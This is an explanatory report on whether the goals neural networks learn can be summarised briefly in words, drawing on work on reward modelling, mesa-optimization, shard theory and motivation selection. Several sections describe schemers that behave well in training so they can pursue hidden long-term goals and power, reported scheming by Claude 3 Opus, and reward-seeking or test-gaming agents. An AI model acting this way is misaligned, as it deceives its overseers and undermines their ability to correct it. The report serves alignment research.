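# Can the Objectives That Neural Networks Learn Be Described Briefly in Words?

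## What would it mean to put a network's objective into words?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called its weights. Engineers set the weights with a training procedure, which starts from random values and changes them a little at a time until the network does well at some task. The trained network tends to produce some outcomes rather than others. A Go program tends to win games, and a chatbot tends to give answers that people rate highly. A network's *learned objective* is whatever in it makes it favour those outcomes. The term leaves open whether this is one goal, many habits, or only a pattern that observers find in the behaviour.

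People usually describe learned objectives in short sentences, such as "it wants to be helpful" or "it seeks reward". Researchers disagree about how much such sentences capture. Some expect training to produce goals simple enough to state. Proponents of shard theory instead expect many influences on behaviour, each active only in certain contexts. A network might also sort the world by concepts that no human language has a word for.

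### How training works

Training a network requires a way to score its outputs. If the task is to label photographs, a formula called the loss function measures how far the network's predicted label is from the correct one. The training procedure calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would have reduced the loss, and moves the weight slightly in that direction. A weight w becomes w − η · ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. After many steps, the network labels most photographs correctly, including ones that were not used in training.

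Many tasks have no list of right answers, so engineers train networks on them with reinforcement learning. The network acts, a program returns a number called the reward, and the training procedure changes the weights to make actions followed by high reward more probable. The result is a *policy*, which *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines as a mapping from the history of actions and observations to a probability for each possible next action. Loosely, the policy determines what the network does in any given situation.

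Nobody can write a formula that scores advice or essays well, so developers show people pairs of responses, ask which is better, and train a second network to predict their choices. This second network, called a *reward model*, can score far more responses than people could read. Chatbot developers usually start with a network that predicts the next word in an enormous body of text, and later use scores from reward models and other sources to turn it into an assistant.

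### Why the score is not the objective

Even if a network simply pursued the score that its developers trained it on, that score is only a proxy for what the designers want, as LaCroix (2024) explains in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*. Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment on Atari games in which such a proxy failed badly. The experimenters froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. As training went on, the reward model's ratings climbed while the actual game score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the reward model wrongly rated highly.

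What the network learns can also differ from what the score rewards. Training uses the score to change the weights but doesn't copy the score into them. Whatever dispositions produced high-scoring behaviour in training will survive, and quite different dispositions can produce the same behaviour there. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives this as one reason why the company's models depart from its written intentions, explaining that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then go wrong in situations that differ from training. Researchers call the fit between the designers' wishes and the score *outer alignment*, and the fit between a sound score and the resulting behaviour *inner alignment*.

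Training can spread traits that the reward function doesn't include. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a toy policy whose reward depended only on a hidden quality of each action. The actions also had an unrewarded trait, whose correlation with quality the researchers could adjust. Training made the trait more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative, even though the reward function was the same. The changes followed the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates the spread of a trait to its covariance with reproductive success, with reward replacing reproductive success in this case.

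OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar case in a commercial product. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The company traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a playful style in an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, this reward tended to favour answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". Yet during training, mentions rose in nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt, where the reward had never applied. Nobody at OpenAI had meant to reward these words, and someone who read the Nerdy prompt, which asked for "playful use of language", would not have predicted them.

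### Why developers need words

The question matters in practice because people use written documents to steer and check these systems. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, is a public document of rules and overridable defaults, written mainly for human readers. OpenAI rejects the idea that a capable model could manage with a short instruction such as "be helpful and safe", because what counts as helpful and safe depends heavily on context and value judgements, and because so short a rule would give people nothing definite to debate. The company also doubts that explicit rules will always capture everything important about a model's behaviour. One of its criteria for success is that people can form accurate expectations about that behaviour, which is close to the standard that a description of a learned objective has to meet.

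*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the character that Anthropic intends for its Claude models. Its one-sentence summary is that Claude should be "exceptionally helpful while also being honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world". The whole document runs to more than 35,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), as Willison noted in *Claude's new constitution* (2026), so Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues evidently did not think the one sentence was enough.

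Both documents state what a company wants, but a model may behave differently. *BMMS* (2026) tested models against the rules that each document marks as hard constraints. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, broke 70.7% of those in OpenAI's Model Spec at least once. Claude Haiku broke none of those in Anthropic's constitution, and Claude Sonnet broke 9.1%. The documents probably account for some of that difference, since every model in the study complied better with the constitution, including models from neither company. A specification may also fail to pick out one behaviour, a problem *BMMS* does not address. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) gave twelve leading models scenarios in which principles conflict. Where the models diverged, it often found contradictions or ambiguities in the specifications.

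Auditors also report in prose. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report that describes unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and internal use. A customer or regulator who reads such a report mostly wants to know what the model will do next, so a list of past incidents is useful to the extent that it supports a general statement about the model.

### Two early statements of the difficulty

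Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, compare the code that trains a network with the trained network. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students understand those lines fairly easily. The trained network consists of millions of weights. Although anyone can inspect them all, nobody can explain how the network distinguishes cats from dogs except by pointing to the weights and the arithmetic.

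Their explanation depends on how far a skill can be compressed. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows of such a short list for Go. Lillicrap and Kording argue that the rules of good Go are heavy-tailed, meaning that after any small number of them, the remaining rules still hold a lot of information about how to play better. Knowledge of the everyday world is similar. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. These facts don't follow from any general principle, and a network that recognises objects as well as people do has to store many of them.

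Lillicrap and Kording grant that a coarser description of the brain can be useful, as temperature and pressure describe a gas without listing its atoms. But they doubt that such a description could perform the brain's complicated tasks. The atoms of a gas are interchangeable and keep traces of their past only briefly, whereas each brain cell may be unique and may carry traces of the animal's whole life.

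This argument is about skill more than purpose. No short text conveys how a strong Go program plays, but "it plays to win" may still accurately describe what its play tends toward. A reader can also use that description to predict moves by working out what a rational player with that aim would do, which philosophers call taking the intentional stance. A strong player could predict many of the program's moves this way, but a beginner could predict very few.

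Leike and colleagues raised this difficulty for objectives themselves. They proposed that a reward model learn what to achieve and a policy learn how to achieve it. They expected the reward model to be easier to interpret, provided that judging outcomes is easier than producing good behaviour. But they warned that its representations might not, by default, "correspond neatly with short natural language expressions". Developers would probably have to train for that correspondence without teaching the model to produce rationalisations. The warning seems especially apt for assistants, because what makes an answer good depends on many details about people and subjects. The objective "give good answers" may therefore involve as much unstated detail as the knowledge of balloons.

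### Length, fidelity and new situations

In this report, a *verbal description* of a network's objective is a statement in ordinary language that lets a reader predict what the network will do. Such a description can succeed or fail in its length, its fidelity, or its predictions outside the training distribution.

A description is *compact* if it is much shorter than a list of the behaviour it predicts. A printout of all the weights completely determines the behaviour, but it is not in words, and it is not compact by any ordinary standard.

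*Fidelity* is the share of the network's behaviour that the description reproduces. A high share can mislead, because much of what an assistant does is easy to guess. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), researchers asked language models to predict their own behaviour in specific situations. The predictions were just as good when the same questions were about "capable AI agents in general", with a correlation of 0.28 between answers and behaviour. A description of a particular model should therefore get credit only for what it adds to a generic account of AI assistants. Researchers can also demand fidelity to the network's internal state. This is harder to check, partly because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons.

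The remaining test is prediction *out of distribution*, in situations unlike those in training. Imagine an assistant whose users in training always preferred to hear the truth. "It tells the truth" and "it pleases the user" are about equally short and fit its behavior in training equally well, but they predict different behavior when a user doesn't want to hear bad news. Possibly neither description fits in that case, because machine learning models typically give meaningful predictions only on inputs from the distribution they were trained on, as Leike and colleagues note.

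### A worked example

Length and fidelity pull against each other, since a longer text can cover more exceptions. Information theory puts both on one scale. Peter Grünwald gives the standard form in *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* (2004): the best hypothesis H for data D is the one that minimises L(H) + L(D|H). Here L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis, and L(D|H) is the number needed to state the data with its help. For a network, the sum becomes

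description length = L(description) + L(behaviour given the description).

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) presents the same sum as the length of a message in which the sender transmits first a model and then the data. An outcome to which the model gave probability Q takes −log Q bits to send, which is almost zero when Q is close to 1 and grows as Q falls.

Suppose a network makes yes/no choices, such as whether to comply with a request, and yes and no are equally likely. A reader with no description of the network needs 1 bit per choice. If each word of a description takes 10 bits, enough to pick one word from a list of 1,024, a 20-word sentence takes 200 bits. If that sentence predicts 90% of the choices, each correctly predicted choice takes −log₂ 0.9 = 0.152 bits and each miss takes −log₂ 0.1 = 3.322 bits, so the average is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits per choice.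 A 500-word document takes 5,000 bits. If it predicts 98% of the choices, the average is 0.141 bits per choice.

| Description | Bits to state it | Bits per choice | Total for 1,000 choices | Total for 100,000 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 20-word sentence, 90% correct | 200 | 0.469 | 669 | 47,100 |
| 500-word document, 98% correct | 5,000 | 0.141 | 5,141 | 19,140 |

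For 1,000 choices, the sentence is best, and the document is worse than no description at all. For 100,000 choices, the document is best by a wide margin. The sentence and the document are equally good at about 14,700 choices. The two columns differ only in how much of the same network's behaviour the description has to account for.

Widely used assistants make a very large number of choices, which favours long documents. At 10 bits a token, the 35,000 tokens of Claude's constitution would take 350,000 bits to transmit. If the text allowed a reader to predict 98% of evenly balanced yes/no choices, which is a generous assumption, it would save that many bits after about 408,000 choices. Transmitting a network with a billion weights at 16 bits each would take 16 billion bits, although the reader would then have no wrong predictions to correct.

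However, the sum counts all errors equally. A document that predicts 98% of choices may miss exactly the 2% in which the model does something dangerous. For a safety audit, a text with lower overall fidelity that covers those cases would be more useful. A short total over past behaviour also doesn't guarantee anything about new situations, since the truthful and the pleasing assistant above would have had the same description length until the day of the bad news.

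### What the reader already knows

The calculation also assumes a reader who can turn a sentence into probabilities. *Self-CTRL* (2026), a paper on training models to match their own stated principles, points out that rules in natural language do not give directly computable likelihoods over responses. A person or another model has to read the rule and judge what follows from it, so the result will depend on the reader's own knowledge and assumptions.

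The two words "Be kind" take 20 bits to encode, and a reader who has the concept of kindness may be able to predict a great deal from them. A reader without the concept first needs an explanation. Suppose the explanation takes 2,000 words, or 20,000 bits, and lets the reader predict 90% of the network's choices. For 1,000 choices, the description and the encoded choices together take about 20,500 bits, roughly twenty times the 1,000 bits needed without a description. For 100,000 choices, they take about 66,900 bits, compared with 100,000 without a description.

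*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) treats the general case, in which sender and receiver must agree on a code beforehand. Their choice determines which hypotheses have short descriptions. Among codes flexible enough to express any computable regularity, the shortest achievable total description lengths differ by at most a constant, regardless of the amount of data. In the example, this constant is the length of the explanation of kindness. It hardly matters when predicting millions of choices, but it can easily determine which hypothesis gives the shortest total when predicting only a few hundred.

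Prior knowledge can also make a description unnecessary. Suppose a reader who has used many AI assistants can already guess 85% of this network's choices. Without any description, recording each choice takes 0.610 bits, or 610 bits for 1,000 choices. With the 20-word sentence, the record takes 669 bits in total, so the sentence is no longer worth including for so short a record, although its fidelity is still 90%.

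Whether an objective can be described briefly therefore depends partly on how much people and networks share. LaCroix points out that people with plenty of common ground can coordinate without complex language, and that they seem to need a richer vocabulary and grammar as the common ground shrinks. There is some reason to expect common ground with language models. Leike and colleagues suggested that an agent able to do a broad range of real-world tasks might already have learned concepts such as fairness and cooperation, which would make it much easier for developers to convey the intended objective. Similarly, Askell and colleagues use terms like "virtue" and "wisdom" in the constitution because they expect Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default.

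These hopes, however, concern telling a network what to pursue. Telling a person what a network does pursue requires that the person's concepts match the network's, and Leike and colleagues also caution that agents without human inductive biases may solve tasks in surprising ways. If a network's counterpart of kindness covers a slightly different set of acts from the human concept, "it is kind" will look like an excellent description until the differing cases come up. The description will be wrong in each of those cases, unless someone can write a longer one that explains the difference.

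## Why might training produce a goal simple enough to state?

A short description of a network's objective is most likely to succeed if the network itself contains a simple objective. In a traditional chess program, programmers define the aim, checkmate, in a few lines of code, and the program uses that same aim in every position to search for a move. Some researchers expect training to produce networks that also search for ways to reach a simple aim, even though nobody wrote that aim down.

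### An objective inside the network

The standard account of this possibility is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019). The paper calls a system an *optimizer* if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective that it explicitly represents. A training procedure is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights for ones that do well on the task. The network it finds may be an optimizer too. The paper calls such a network a *mesa-optimizer* and its objective the *mesa-objective*, which can differ from the *base objective* that the training procedure uses.

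Anyone who located a network's mesa-objective and translated it into words would have a description of the network's goal. This fits goal realism, the view that a system's goals are real internal causes of what it does. Behaviour alone doesn't establish that a system has such an objective. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, yet it maximises an invented objective that gives 1 point to whatever it does and 0 to everything else. That objective is useless as a description because it only repeats the behaviour. A network that searches is more likely to have an objective worth stating, since it would push toward the same outcome in many situations. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that this is an assumption, and that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent objective.

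One reason training might find a network that searches is that search can compress a complicated policy. Suppose the task is to get through a single long maze, and the training procedure favours short programs. A program that lists every turn gets longer as the maze does, while one that can find a path through any maze stays the same length. If the maze is long enough, the general program is shorter, so training on that one maze may produce a program that solves all mazes.

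Hubinger and colleagues also offer a toy model of why varied environments favour search. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Training supplies P bits in total, and there are N situations that each need a different policy. The network performs x bits of search in whatever situation it meets, and building a network that can do so costs training f(x) bits. Training spends the rest on ready-made habits, which it must spread over all N situations. Each situation therefore receives

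(P − f(x))/N + x

bits, and the model assumes that training finds the x that makes this total largest. For illustration, let P be 10,000 and f(x) be x². With 2 situations, the best network does 1 bit of search and relies on about 5,000 bits of habit in each. With 20 situations, the figures are 10 bits of search and 495 of habit. With 200, search provides all 100 bits and habit none.

Other pressures favour habits over search. Search takes time, so a penalty on slow computation makes training less likely to produce it. Training also changes weights in small steps, so it may never reach a search algorithm that is useless until most of it is in place. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues thought that finely tuned habits generally suited many existing models better than search, because developers used far more computing power to train a model than to run it.

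Even a compact search procedure could have a long objective. But many objectives fit the same training data, and Hubinger and colleagues expect some of them to be simpler than the base objective. They use human evolution as an example. Food and pain are easy for a brain to represent because they relate directly to sensory input. A brain that cared about spreading its genes instead would have needed an inborn model of DNA, and a child would have had to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later.

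### From compressed beliefs to simple goals

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has laid out a more ambitious argument that goals become simpler as systems become more intelligent. He presents it as a reconstruction of ideas from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, and does not endorse it.

Ngo's argument starts from the premise that intelligence requires compression. A system that recognises a cat in a grid of pixels can store the pattern and a few leftover details instead of every pixel. Scientists reach their theories by many routes, but successful theories summarise a lot of data compactly. Ngo suggests that intelligent systems must do the same, whatever their training method.

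His next premise is that the simplest goals are ones a system can evaluate by scoring many small parts of the world separately and adding up the scores, because these need no account of how the parts interact. He also counts goals with a broad scope as simple. His example is a system that makes "squiggles", tiny molecular patterns with no value to anyone. A goal of making as many as possible in one room is hard to define exactly, because what counts as a room depends on human customs and has many borderline cases. A limit taken from physics, such as the region that light from here could ever reach, is easier to define.

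Together the premises suggest that increasingly intelligent systems will drift toward a goal like making squiggles everywhere. Penalising squiggle-making in training might not prevent this, because a system that understood its situation could behave well in training so that it could pursue its goal later. Its behaviour in training would then hardly depend on the goal, and a general pressure toward simple representations could keep simplifying the goal without reducing reward. Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar state, in which the objective of a system that cooperates purely for strategic reasons changes only through random drift and through penalties on length or computing time.

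Ngo draws a parallel with utilitarian philosophers, who may start by valuing honesty, dignity and kindness and end up treating them all as means to a single quantity, such as pleasure. This shift may hardly change their everyday conduct, but it greatly changes their answers to unusual thought experiments. If the argument is right, a very short sentence could describe an advanced system's goal, except for the shape of the squiggle. Ngo considers claims about which goals are simplest vague and speculative.

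### Which motivations training selects

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) argue in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* that a motivation gains influence over a network's behaviour when it produces actions that cause training to strengthen it. They define a motivation for X as a computation that favours the actions the network predicts will lead to X. They use the term to predict behaviour and don't claim that the network has a distinct part for each motivation.

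Their main example is a coding agent. Its reward in each training episode is the number of test cases its code passes plus a score from a reward model. Some tests contain mistakes. An agent motivated only to pass the correct tests does fairly well, but it could earn more by also passing the mistaken tests and writing whatever the reward model scores highly. When the reward is flawed in this way, training favours other motivations over the one the developers intended.

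Several different motivations could earn the maximum reward in training. A *fitness-seeker* pursues reward or something else closely tied to being selected, such as influence over how the deployed model behaves. A *schemer* pursues a consequence of being selected, such as a large number of paperclips in the distant future, and seeks reward as a means to that end. A *kludge* is a mixture of narrower motivations, such as passing correct tests, passing mistaken tests and scoring well with the reward model, in the proportions that earn the most reward. Models with these different motivations could write the same code in training but behave very differently afterwards.

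Reward can't separate fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges, so Mallen and Shlegeris turn to other influences, which they call implicit priors. A fitness-seeker or schemer may need fewer weights to represent its motivation, because one goal covers every context. Schemers are also favoured because a vast range of long-term goals would lead a system to seek reward in training. Speed favours kludges, because a rule made for one context needs less computation than reasoning from a general goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) adds that a schemer needs some reasoning about when to stop seeking reward. That reasoning may deteriorate if training never exercises it, leaving a fitness-seeker.

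Training also stops well short of the maximum reward. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without adopting some forms of cheating that would have increased their reward, because the models never tried them. The toy policy in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* has the same limitation, because a trait can neither spread nor decline if no available action displays it. A simple goal that would earn full reward may therefore never begin to develop.

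### How long each description would be

"It does whatever earns the most reward" is seven words, or 70 bits at the rate of 10 bits a word used earlier. It needs some refinement, because "reward" is ambiguous. As Redwood Research points out, a model might pursue the total reward for an episode, meaning a set of actions that share a reward. Or it might pursue the *return* on each action, which is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later rewards usually counting for less:

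G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ sets how much later rewards count. When training gives one reward at the end of an episode, as is common for language models, both aims lead to the same behaviour. They could lead to different behaviour in a long plan, because a model whose only goal is a high return on its current action has less reason to cooperate with its own later actions. The description could specify which aim is meant in another sentence or two and still be compact.

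A schemer's description must also name its final goal. The large number of possible goals makes a schemer more likely to arise, but also makes any particular schemer harder to describe. Specifying one of a million equally likely goals takes about 20 bits, or about two words, but a goal that no common phrase expresses would take far more. Even an incomplete description could be useful, since Mallen and Shlegeris expect schemers with almost any long-term goal to seek long-term power. They caution that a schemer may not have the same goal in every context. Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, occasionally schemed to protect animal welfare in some contexts and to avoid harm in others, though it may have cared about both throughout.

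The length of a kludge's description depends on how many motivations it contains. If developers use only five kinds of reward, five motivations might suffice, and a 20-word sentence for each would come to 1,000 bits. Five thousand narrow habits would take a million bits at the same rate. In the extreme case, each motivation applies to one context and aims at the action that the network takes there anyway. Mallen and Shlegeris note that their definition allows this and can therefore represent any behaviour. Such a description would have the same defect as the bottle cap's objective. The case for a compact goal therefore depends on training favouring motivations that cover many contexts, and being able to describe the network in terms of motivations doesn't guarantee that.

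### Why varied training may favour general strategies

The main reason to expect a simple goal is that narrow habits fail in new environments. When a network has no suitable habit for a task but can work out what would earn reward, training strengthens whatever general motivation led it to work that out. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to how language models learn text. Training on a passage strengthens both the model's memory of that passage and the general patterns that help predict it, but other passages strengthen those patterns too.

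*Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, turns this idea into a mathematical toy model. It divides a model's attempts at each task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. Both kinds can eventually earn full reward, but they may start at different levels of skill and improve at different speeds. Progress in one environment carries over partly to similar environments. In simulations, reward-seeking became more common as the number of environments grew, provided that it gave an advantage in skill on average and carried over at least as well as task-specific skills. The rarer it was at the start, the more environments it needed to dominate, with each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplying the required number by about the same factor.

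The result depends heavily on those provisos. One reader objected that reasoning about reward uses resources, and that training shouldn't favour it if it merely depends on skills that the network must learn for each environment anyway. The reader also noted that arithmetic, which isn't a goal, probably carries over well between environments too. Varied training might therefore produce general skills without a general motivation.

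Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, describes more formally how traits spread during training. Its framework, *trait selection decomposition*, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so researchers can test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. Apollo Research and its collaborators also tested the framework on several kinds of reinforcement learning. If varied training does favour reward-seeking, as *Physics of RL* suggests, that strengthens the case for compact descriptions, because a strategy that works everywhere doesn't need a separate clause for each environment. But existing training may not be varied enough for a general motivation to become dominant. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, looked for an effect of reinforcement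 learning that Apollo Research and OpenAI had reported and did not find it in the open model Olmo 3.

### Simple for the network and simple in English

These arguments concern what is simple for a network to represent, but a goal that is simple for the network may take a long explanation in words. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a possible case, the *wireheader*, which cares about certain patterns in its own activations. Training has tied those patterns to the causes of being selected, much as evolution tied happiness to things that helped people survive. For the network, the goal might be as simple as a high value along one direction in its activations. A person could report that the network "seeks high values of this pattern", but couldn't predict much from that without knowing what produces the pattern.

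The mismatch could also make goals easier to describe in words. Ngo's example assumes that "room" is a complex concept because an exact definition would be long. But a language model has presumably already learned the concept from human writing, so a goal that uses it may need few additional weights. Mallen and Shlegeris similarly suggest that the motivations developers intend could start with an advantage, because written specifications and imitation of people make them salient to the model. The simplest goals available to such networks may well be easy to express in English, and would then be less like squiggles than Ngo's argument predicts.

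### Compressing beliefs and compressing goals

It is also doubtful that a system that compresses its beliefs will compress its goals too. A better theory of the planets can replace a table of observations and still predict them, so nothing is lost. But someone who replaces the goals of honesty and kindness with the single goal of total pleasure will sometimes choose differently, so a system that cares about its present goals has a reason to avoid such a change. It could compress its knowledge of how to be honest and still value honesty.

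The pressure to save space may also be weak. Claude's constitution, at 350,000 bits, would take up about 0.002% of the 16 billion bits in a network with a billion weights, so replacing a goal of that length with a single sentence would save almost no space. Mallen and Shlegeris make a related distinction between the simplicity of a goal by itself and the simplicity of all the weights involved in pursuing it. Arguments for simple goals usually rely on the first, while a penalty on weights acts on the second.

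Yudkowsky accepts that the goals may not be simple. In reply to Ngo's argument, he guessed that about one in four uncontrolled superintelligences would spend most of their resources on tiny squiggles, though he said the figure could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. He also said he wouldn't be shocked if their goals were far more complicated than human ones. He suggested that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights, might create preferences much faster than evolution and human learning do. A system might then keep many of those preferences after reflecting on its values, though he thought this much less likely. Alternatively, detailed noise might enter an early stage of the system's reflection and become permanent. His wider argument about the danger depends only on the goals having no value to people, whether or not they are simple.

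### Pointing at a target and spelling it out

The fitness-seeker has the shortest description of all, "it does whatever the grader rewards", but that description leaves out what the grader rewards. If the grader is a short list of tests, a reader can look them up. If it is a reward model with a billion weights, writing it out in full takes 16 billion bits, although a reader who knows what human raters like could still guess many of its scores. That reader would probably not have guessed the reward that led ChatGPT to use the word "goblin" so often.

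Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two ways a network might represent its goal. Training could adjust the network's own objective until it matches the base objective, or the network could learn about the base objective as a fact about its surroundings and have an objective that "points to" that knowledge. In the second case, the pointer may be simple even if the thing it points to is complicated. But the network must first learn what the base objective is, and Hubinger and colleagues worry that a network with that knowledge may already have begun to cooperate for strategic reasons. Training would then put little pressure on the network to develop the pointer.

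A pointer and a spelled-out goal also lead to different predictions in new situations. If developers corrected the mistaken tests in the coding example, a network with a pointer would follow the new tests, while one with a built-in habit of satisfying the old tests might continue as before. In deployment there may be no grader. Redwood Research considers it unclear what a reward-seeker would do then, but thinks it might well act as though it were still in training. To predict its behaviour, a reader would need to know which grader the network would assume and what that grader would reward.

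## Why might training produce a patchwork of habits instead?

A compact goal is likely only if training favours motivations that cover many contexts. According to shard theory, which the AI researchers Alex Turner, Quintin Pope and others set out in 2022, reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and those computations ran in a particular context. A network that earns reward in many contexts should therefore end up with many separate influences on its behaviour instead of one compact goal. Each influence is a *shard*, a computation that past reinforcement has strengthened and that steers behaviour in certain contexts.

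### How a shard forms

Turner and Pope first developed the theory to explain people. They assume that genes leave most of the cortex's detailed wiring random at birth, that the brain learns by predicting its own sensory input, and that simple inborn circuits deliver reward.

Their main example is a baby whose inborn circuits deliver a reward when she is hungry and tastes sugar. She happens to grab a pouch of juice and sip from it. The reward strengthens the computations that led to the sip, such as "if a pouch is in the middle of my view, reach for it". At this stage she has only a reflex, so a pouch behind her has no effect on what she does.

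Later she learns to keep track of objects she can't see. Suppose she knows there is juice behind her and happens to turn around. Seeing the pouch triggers the old reflex, and she drinks. The reward now also strengthens turning around when juice is behind her. After many such episodes, the reflexes connect with her knowledge of the room and a simple ability to plan. Turner and Pope describe the resulting juice shard as "bidding" for plans that lead to juice. Other shards, formed around toys or friendly adults, bid for other plans. Her behavior depends on which shards her situation activates and how strongly.

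The juice shard steers the child toward juice rather than reward, because the computations that ran before each reward were about juice pouches. If she later learned that a wire in her brain could trigger the sugar reward directly, the juice shard would steer her away from getting one, because she would then drink less juice.

The theory also offers an explanation for some familiar inconsistencies. A person who wants to eat fewer sweets may avoid the supermarket aisle that sells them. An agent with one fixed set of preferences about sweets and health wouldn't need to, because it could walk down the aisle and buy nothing. According to Turner and Pope, the sweets shard is most active when sweets are in sight, so shards that can plan ahead keep the person out of the aisle.

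They give a similar explanation for why people can't list all their values. Someone who thinks about morality in one situation activates only some of their shards and finds a principle that suits those shards. A counterexample describes a situation that activates other shards. If networks are like this, a description of a network's objectives that seems complete in one context may leave out influences that appear only in another.

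### What reward does to an agent

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, applies the same reasoning to AI. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward, and argues that reinforcement learning won't generally produce such agents. He also argues that a reward function strengthens some computations and weakens others, so it shouldn't be read as a statement of how good each outcome is.

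Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that ran before it, which are about trash. Eventually the robot may learn that the button changes its own network. It could then press the button itself, but that would strengthen button-pressing at the expense of putting trash away, which its existing computations favour. If Turner is right, "it does whatever earns the most reward" is false of most trained agents, and a correct description would have to name the things that accompanied reward in training.

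Turner limits the argument to policy-gradient methods, which directly make rewarded actions more likely. Some other algorithms store an estimated value for every situation and repeatedly pass the value of a highly rewarded situation back to the situations that lead to it. If such an algorithm runs for long enough, it will find a large reward wherever it is. Turner gives the example of an agent that ends up travelling across the world to take cocaine. According to a forum question titled *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern disagrees and thinks reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

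Turner also allowed that varied training might favour reasoning about reward. He has since withdrawn one of his arguments, that an agent would form other values before it learned what reward was. A language model is trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so it may already contain computations about reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously from ordinary reinforcement learning.

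### Clean and messy goals

Carlsmith, in *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, describes two ways a network might have goals. In the clean case, one part of the network, the "goal slot", contains the goal. The rest, including its knowledge and its ability to reason about means and ends, would serve any goal in the slot equally well. In the messy case, goal-directed behaviour emerges from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires, and the goals are hard to separate from the beliefs and skills. A kludge, the mixture of narrow motivations described earlier, would be closer to the messy case.

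Carlsmith places humans somewhere in the middle of a spectrum between acting on habit and reasoning about how to reach a goal. People can work out how to do a task they have never done before, but they also grab a cookie when they pass the jar, even if they didn't want one a moment earlier. A bond trader with good rules of thumb will often do better than one who reasons through every trade, although the same rules would fail in another market. Carlsmith expects AI systems to face the same trade-off.

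Messy goals are harder to describe because they affect how well an agent does things as well as what it tries to do. Carlsmith imagines two equally able people who apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the job so he can donate his wages to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals and enjoys the work for its own sake. Fred would probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion would distract him and make him handle the animals more gently. Someone who knew only that Bob wanted to earn as much as possible for charity would misjudge how well he would do the job.

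### Are goals more basic than behaviour?

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Pope reject goal realism, which treats goals as coming before behaviour, in favour of *goal reductionism*. On this view, a network learns a collection of heuristics, each active in certain contexts, and people may then choose to summarise the resulting behaviour by attributing a goal to the network. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and others have held related views about minds in general.

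Belrose and Pope dispute the argument that scheming is likely because so many different goals would lead a network to scheme. That argument treats goals as basic items from which training picks one. They offer a parallel case, in which researchers trained a network on 992 problems in adding four-digit numbers. The network generalised to new problems, even though almost every function that fits those 992 answers gets most other sums wrong. Counting functions would therefore have led to the wrong prediction. Belrose and Pope see no better reason to trust a count of goals, unless goals are more fundamental than behaviour.

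They doubt that training would produce a separate goal slot, because a network that could serve any goal would have to store information that is useless for its current one and couldn't take shortcuts that work only for that goal. Engineers also generally get better results from training a whole network on a task than from assembling it from separately trained, reusable modules. The argument seems strongest for networks with one narrow job. An assistant receives a new task from every user, so training rewards it for being able to pursue many different goals.

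Belrose and Pope also deny that a goal must have precise content. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't distinguish frogs that aim at flies from frogs that aim at small black dots, since both catch the same flies. Fodor treated this as an objection to the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope think it is a mistake to assume that the frog has exactly one of these goals. Either description predicts the frog's behaviour as long as the only small black dots it sees are flies.

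### The hospital planner

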